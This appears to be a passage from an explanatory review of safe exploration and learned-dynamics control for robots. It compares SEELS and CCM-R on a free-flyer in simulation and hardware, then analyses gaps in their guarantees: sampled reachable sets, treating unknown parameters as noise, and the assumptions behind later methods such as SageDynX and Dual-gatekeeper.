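| SEELS, δ = 0.2 | 2.3 | 91.6% | 100% | 95.6% | 89.6 ± 3.8% |
| SEELS, δ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 87.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 82.8 ± 4.7% |
| Parameter uncertainty ignored | 0 | 58.8% | 99.6% | 39.2% | 37.2 ± 6.0% |
| Random features, δ = 0.1 | 1.0 | 84.0% | 95.6% | 65.2% | 54.4% |

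A run counts as a success only if the robot satisfied every constraint and reached the goal, so the success rate can be lower than the share of runs that were safe. For SEELS with δ = 0.1, the columns for obstacles and state limits imply that between 91.6% and 92.4% of runs were safe.

Lew and colleagues conclude that SEELS met its required success rate at every setting. It exceeded the required rates of 80% for δ = 0.2 and 50% for δ = 0.5 by a large margin. For δ = 0.1, the observed rate was exactly the required 90%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 86%, so the true rate could be too low. In a separate set of runs with 2,500 samples and both training penalties, the success rate for δ = 0.1 was 93.2%.

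The comparison with the other two methods is much clearer. The planner that ignored parameter uncertainty never explored, and it failed in most runs. The random-feature model used 128 features of the same general type as CCM-R's. Lew and colleagues attribute its failures to a violation of the second assumption, since these features could not represent the dynamics well enough to predict many steps ahead. The model explored only once per run on average, which suggests its confidence sets shrank around inaccurate predictions.

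At the lower noise level, with 1,000 samples, SEELS succeeded in 93.2% of runs for δ = 0.1, 93.6% for δ = 0.2 and 93.2% for δ = 0.5. Because δ made so little difference, Lew and colleagues suspect that most of the failures came from sampled reachable sets that were too small. The planner that ignored parameter uncertainty did even worse here, at 19.6%, probably because its only safety margin covered the disturbances and shrank with the noise.

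### The hardware runs

The physical free-flyer has a mass of about 16 kilograms and floats on air bearings over a granite table. It moves using eight gas thrusters, which each produce at most 0.4 newtons of force. The table tilts slightly, and the robot gets lighter as it uses gas. Lew and colleagues retrained the model to include the tilt and added a feedback controller to keep the robot near its plan. Between phases, another controller held the robot in place while a computer took about five seconds to compute the next exploratory plans.

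In the run described in detail, the robot first used almost no thrust and let the tilt move it. The training data covered sideways forces of up to 0.3 newtons along each axis, and until the robot had learned the actual force, a stronger push could have carried it past a safety limit. It then made two exploratory movements with more thrust to learn its mass and moment of inertia, and reached the goal without violating a constraint. The robot hit obstacles when its planner ignored parameter uncertainty, even with the feedback.

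SEELS also worked with other obstacle layouts and in a test where the robot grasped a payload. In two further runs, the robot reached one goal and then went to another without exploring again. The results show that the method can work on a real robot, but they don't give a failure rate because Lew and colleagues do not report how many hardware runs they made.

Some runs did not reach the goal. In some, the model adapted incorrectly because of noisy measurements and differences between the simulation and the real robot. In others, the trajectory optimizer found no solution or the gas tanks were too empty to deliver the planned force. In all these cases, the robot continued to explore safely inside the initial safe set. Where the mismatch between simulation and robot caused the incorrect adaptation, the theorem's assumptions about the features and the prior may have been false, so the theorem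 may not have applied.

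## How much do the guarantees cover, and which gaps have been closed?

The guarantees of both methods are proved as theorems, but the programs that controlled the robots did not meet every condition of those theorems. Some of these gaps come from approximations that made the computation feasible, and others from assumptions about the robot that may be false. Later work has narrowed several of the gaps, usually by making other assumptions.

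### From the learned model to the robot

If the fitted model has a control contraction metric, feedback can stabilize that model. This guarantee extends to the robot only if the contraction condition holds throughout the region, the robot uses the controller that comes with the metric, and the model's error has a known bound.

Suppose all three are in place and the predicted rate of change is never off by more than d. Feedback then shrinks the tracking error at rate λ while the model's mistakes keep adding to it, and in the long run the tracking error is at most

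√(w̄/w̲) · d/λ.

With Singh and colleagues' contraction rate of 0.1, a model error of 0.1 allows a tracking error of 1 or more. Their CCM-R models of the simulated drone had average errors between 0.138 and 0.342 on fresh data, so even a complete certificate would have given only a loose bound on tracking error.

The tests did not meet the first two conditions. The controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, and the simulation's 2,426 constraint points would form a regular grid with fewer than four values for each of the six state variables.

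Singh and colleagues reply that the condition serves as a regularizer. They present their results as support for the conjecture that stabilizability constraints "help prune the hypothesis space" in a way that suits planning and feedback. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the claim. The case for CCM-R then rests on the flight tests, and the theorem explains why the constraint might help.

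In principle, the gap between samples is simple to close. If the largest eigenvalue in the condition changes by at most K per unit of distance, and every state lies within r of a sample, a margin of Kr at the samples proves the condition everywhere. But halving r, which halves the required margin, takes 64 times as many samples in six dimensions.

Other methods make claims about the real system by first bounding the model's error. Dean and colleagues (2019), cited by Singh and colleagues, did this for linear systems. They derived how fast the fitted model converges to the true one and designed a controller that respects the safety limits despite the remaining error. For nonlinear systems, *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists contraction-based planners among the methods that enforce safety under model uncertainty, but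 these planners treat the bounds on the uncertainty as fixed.

*Adaptive-Control-Oriented Meta-Learning for Nonlinear Systems* (2021), by Richards, Azizan, Slotine and Pavone, tried a different kind of control-oriented learning. It combined meta-learning with an adaptive controller, which adjusts itself as the robot moves. Lew and colleagues credit this approach with efficient tracking but think it needs further analysis before it can offer formal guarantees in safety-critical use.

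### Reachable sets from samples

The safety theorem for SEELS assumes exact reachable sets, which are too hard to compute for a neural-network model. Lew and colleagues rejected several standard approximations. Methods that bound each step separately don't account for the weights staying the same throughout a plan, so their sets grow too fast. Methods based on how quickly the dynamics can change would have been so conservative that the robot would never have found the goal reachable.

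They used RandUP instead, which Lew and Pavone (2020) introduced in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*. It has three steps:

1. Draw M random combinations of weights from the confidence set and disturbances from their bounds.
2. Run the model forward under the planned inputs once for each combination.
3. At each time step, take the convex hull of the M resulting states, the smallest convex set that contains them.

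RandUP requires only continuous dynamics and bounded unknowns, and its rollouts can run in parallel. As the number of samples M grows, the convex hull of the sampled states converges to that of the true reachable set. The sampled hull never extends beyond the true one, because the modelled robot could reach every sampled state. A plan based on too few samples can therefore look safe when it isn't.

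The shortfall is small with one unknown but much larger with many. Nine values drawn uniformly from an interval span 80% of it on average, and 99 values span 98%. In the free-flyer model, each state entry has 32 features. If a predicted position depends linearly on that many weights, and the planner draws them uniformly from a ball, the largest deviation among 2,500 samples is typically about 55% of the true maximum. Ten times as many samples raise this only to about 63%.

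This explains why Lew and colleagues saw more successes as they increased M, because larger hulls make the planner reject plans with too little clearance. It also fits their explanation for the failures at low noise. The success rates were still high, perhaps because the true weights rarely lie in the worst direction. The program also added some margin around obstacles by enclosing the samples in a box and the box in an ellipsoid, which in two dimensions extends about 1.4 times as far as the box along each axis.

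Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, dealt with the shortfall by padding the hull with a margin ε on all sides. They proved how many samples make the padded hull contain the whole reachable set with a chosen probability. Let L bound how much the final state can change per unit change in the sampled unknowns. The proof covers the boundary of the set of unknowns with N balls of radius ε/(2L). If every ball contains a sample, each boundary point is within ε/L of a sample, so the state it leads to is within ε of a sampled state. If a sample lands within ε/(2L) of any given boundary point with probability at least p, the chance that the padded hull misses part of the reachable set is at most

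N(1 − p)^M.

The proof also assumes that the boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the unknowns.

In the one-parameter robot from the previous section, θ initially lies within 0.44 of its estimate, and five steps with u = 1 multiply any error in θ by five. If we leave out the disturbances, the boundary consists of two points, so N = 2. With ε = 0.5, the balls have radius 0.05 and p is 0.05/0.88, or about 0.057. Reducing the chance of failure to 1% then requires 91 samples.

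For SEELS, uniform sampling would need billions of rollouts even for a very coarse margin, because halving the radius of a 32-dimensional ball divides its volume by about four billion. The main tests used 2,500 rollouts and no padding. The bound therefore closes the gap for problems with few unknowns, but it does not certify the free-flyer's plans. Lew, Janson and colleagues applied the padded method to checking a neural-network controller, where it was more accurate and much faster than earlier methods. They also applied it to a robust controller on hardware.

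### Why an unknown constant is not noise

RandUP draws the weights once per rollout and new disturbances at every step. Some other methods treat unknown parameters as disturbances, which can make the predicted uncertainty far too small. For example, a constant error of one unit per step adds up to 25 units over 25 steps, while independent errors of the same typical size partly cancel, and their sum is typically about 5.

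In *On the Problem of Reformulating Systems with Uncertain Dynamics*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2021) found four papers that replace a fixed unknown parameter with Brownian motion, the continuous-time form of noise drawn independently at each step, and then prove stability or safety for the noisy system. One of the four, *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* (2020), by Nakka and colleagues, uses a trajectory optimization approach similar to the Stanford group's.

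Lew, Sharma and colleagues show with a simple feedback system that such a proof may not carry over. Take

ẋ = (θ + k)x,

where θ is a fixed unknown drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ̄ and variance 1, and the engineer sets the gain k to −(θ̄ + 1). If θ exceeds its mean by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time, x grows without limit. In the version with Brownian motion, x converges to zero with probability one. An engineer who analysed only that version would declare the controller stable, although it fails for about one system in six.

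They concede that the noise version may sometimes be conservative. For ẋ = θ, where θ has mean zero and variance 1, the true standard deviation of x at time t is t. The noise version gives √t, which is larger until t = 1. They also conjecture that over long horizons, ordinary feedback may stabilize a system with a fixed unknown parameter better than it stabilizes the noisy version. But a safety proof for the noisy system would need a further argument before it applied to a robot with a fixed payload. Their suggested remedies include confidence sets that hold jointly over time, as in SEELS.

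### When the assumptions fail

SEELS assumes that some choice of last-layer weights reproduces the unknown dynamics exactly. In an appendix, Lew and colleagues relax this for a general linear model by allowing an error of up to Δ in each prediction. This adds at most √t · Δ to the radius β_t of the confidence set.

In the one-parameter example, this adds at most tΔ/(1 + t) to the half-width after t inputs of ±1. With Δ = 0.05, the half-width after nine inputs rises from 0.11 to about 0.155. Collecting more data doesn't remove the extra term, which approaches 0.05, because a persistent prediction error of 0.05 can be indistinguishable from an error in θ. The reachable sets would also have to allow for Δ at every step.

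Lew and colleagues left fully extending their safety theorem, and finding Δ, to future work. They argue that their tests show that assuming the model can represent the dynamics exactly is not limiting when the network is expressive. The simulations support this, because the training data came from the same simulator. However, the model adapted incorrectly in some hardware runs, which is a reason for more caution.

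The theorem also requires the dynamics to stay the same throughout a run. The update weighs old and new data equally, so the confidence set keeps shrinking even if the payload changes. Suppose the one-parameter robot has estimated θ perfectly after nine inputs, and θ then jumps by 0.5. After nine more inputs, the estimate is still off by about 0.26, but the confidence set extends only 0.08 to either side of it, so the planner would rely on a set that excludes the true value. Lew and colleagues suggest continual meta-learning for such cases, which would need a new safety analysis. Naveed and colleagues' 2026 method also assumes constant parameters.

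Lew and colleagues' proof that a safe exploratory plan always exists relies on using the known controller for one step. They assume only that this controller works for payloads that could occur. But the planner accepts a plan only if it ends in the initial safe set for every weight vector in the confidence set, and some of those vectors may not correspond to any real payload. The assumption therefore appears too weak to support this part of the proof.

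The step can fail for the one-parameter robot. Suppose the safe set is all positions between −1 and 1, and the known controller is u = −x. If real payloads give values of θ between 0.1 and 0.5, this controller always keeps the robot in the safe set. But with a starting estimate of 0.3, the confidence set for θ runs from −0.14 to 0.74. At x = 1, θ = −0.14 would move the robot to 1.14, so the planner would reject the one-step plan.

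The robot is still safe, since it can apply the known controller and remain in the set. But the planner could have no plan that it accepts, so the claim that exploration can always continue needs a stronger assumption. One repair is to require the safe set to be invariant for every model still considered possible, and to ensure that new data can only rule models out. Prajapat and colleagues do both in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, but this makes a suitable set harder to find. They suggest sampling many possible models and looking for a single Lyapunov function (an energy-like quantity that decreases over time) that works for all of them.

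### Will exploration ever be enough?

Prajapat and colleagues criticize Lew and colleagues for assuming without proof that exploration will eventually make the goal reachable. They also discuss a 2023 method by Soloperto and colleagues that guarantees exploration, but only in the limit of infinite time and without probabilistic noise.

Their own method requires each plan to be safe under every model still possible and, under at least one of those models, to visit a state where the prediction is still too uncertain. The robot may follow the predicted path to that state, or it may stray far from the path, which can happen only if the model was uncertain somewhere along the way. In both cases the robot collects data where the model was uncertain, so each plan yields at least one informative measurement.

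Prajapat and colleagues assume that the dynamics are smooth, which limits how much there is to learn, and prove that exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. Their bound on that number grows at least fourfold when the tolerance on the measurements is halved. By the end of exploration, with high probability, the robot can certify essentially every policy that is safe with some margin and that it can reach by gradually changing a policy already known to be safe. It may miss a safe policy that can't be reached this way, since finding it could require an unsafe experiment.

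They then add a version called SageDynX, which learns only what the task requires. It compares the best reward that any remaining model allows with the reward it can guarantee, and stops when the two are close. It can also replan after each useful measurement without first returning to the safe set, as long as a safe way back exists.

These results need assumptions that SEELS avoids. The engineer must know a bound on the complexity of the dynamics, and the robot must be able to move between any two states in the safe set under every possible model. SageDynX also requires the dynamics inside that set to be known almost exactly from the start. Noise limits the accuracy that can be guaranteed. If small errors grow from step to step, the constants also grow exponentially with the planning horizon. For example, an error that grows by 20% per step is about 95 times larger after 25 steps.

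Every plan must also end in the safe set. The free-flyer's one-way trip to a goal would meet this requirement only if the safe set included the goal, so the theorem does not automatically close the gap in the SEELS proof.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone and a simulated racing car, with ten random seeds each. Its cumulative regret, the accumulated gap from a controller that knows the true dynamics, was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that did not learn and one that explored for a fixed period before starting the task. The tests did not include SEELS, so they do not show whether it or SageDynX is faster. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds.

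Naveed and colleagues consider whether exploration is worthwhile. At each planning time, their method, Dual-gatekeeper, pairs an exploratory manoeuvre with a backup that continues the mission without exploring. It allows the manoeuvre only if both are safe and the predicted extra cost is within a fixed budget. The actual extra cost can exceed the budget, which limits only the predicted cost.

The method assumes that engineers know the form of the equations and that the unknown constants lie within known ranges. Given a hard bound on the disturbance, these assumptions let the deterministic version discard every parameter value that contradicts the data. In the one-parameter example, a single input of 1 would confine θ to within 0.05 of the observed movement, while the SEELS confidence set still extended 0.11 to either side after nine inputs, partly because the example uses a generous value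 of σ. The deterministic version depends heavily on the bound, since a single disturbance above it could eliminate the true value.

Dual-gatekeeper stops at the start if it cannot verify any backup. It therefore suits a robot that can already carry out its mission safely and might do so more efficiently with a better model, rather than a robot like the free-flyer, which has to explore first.
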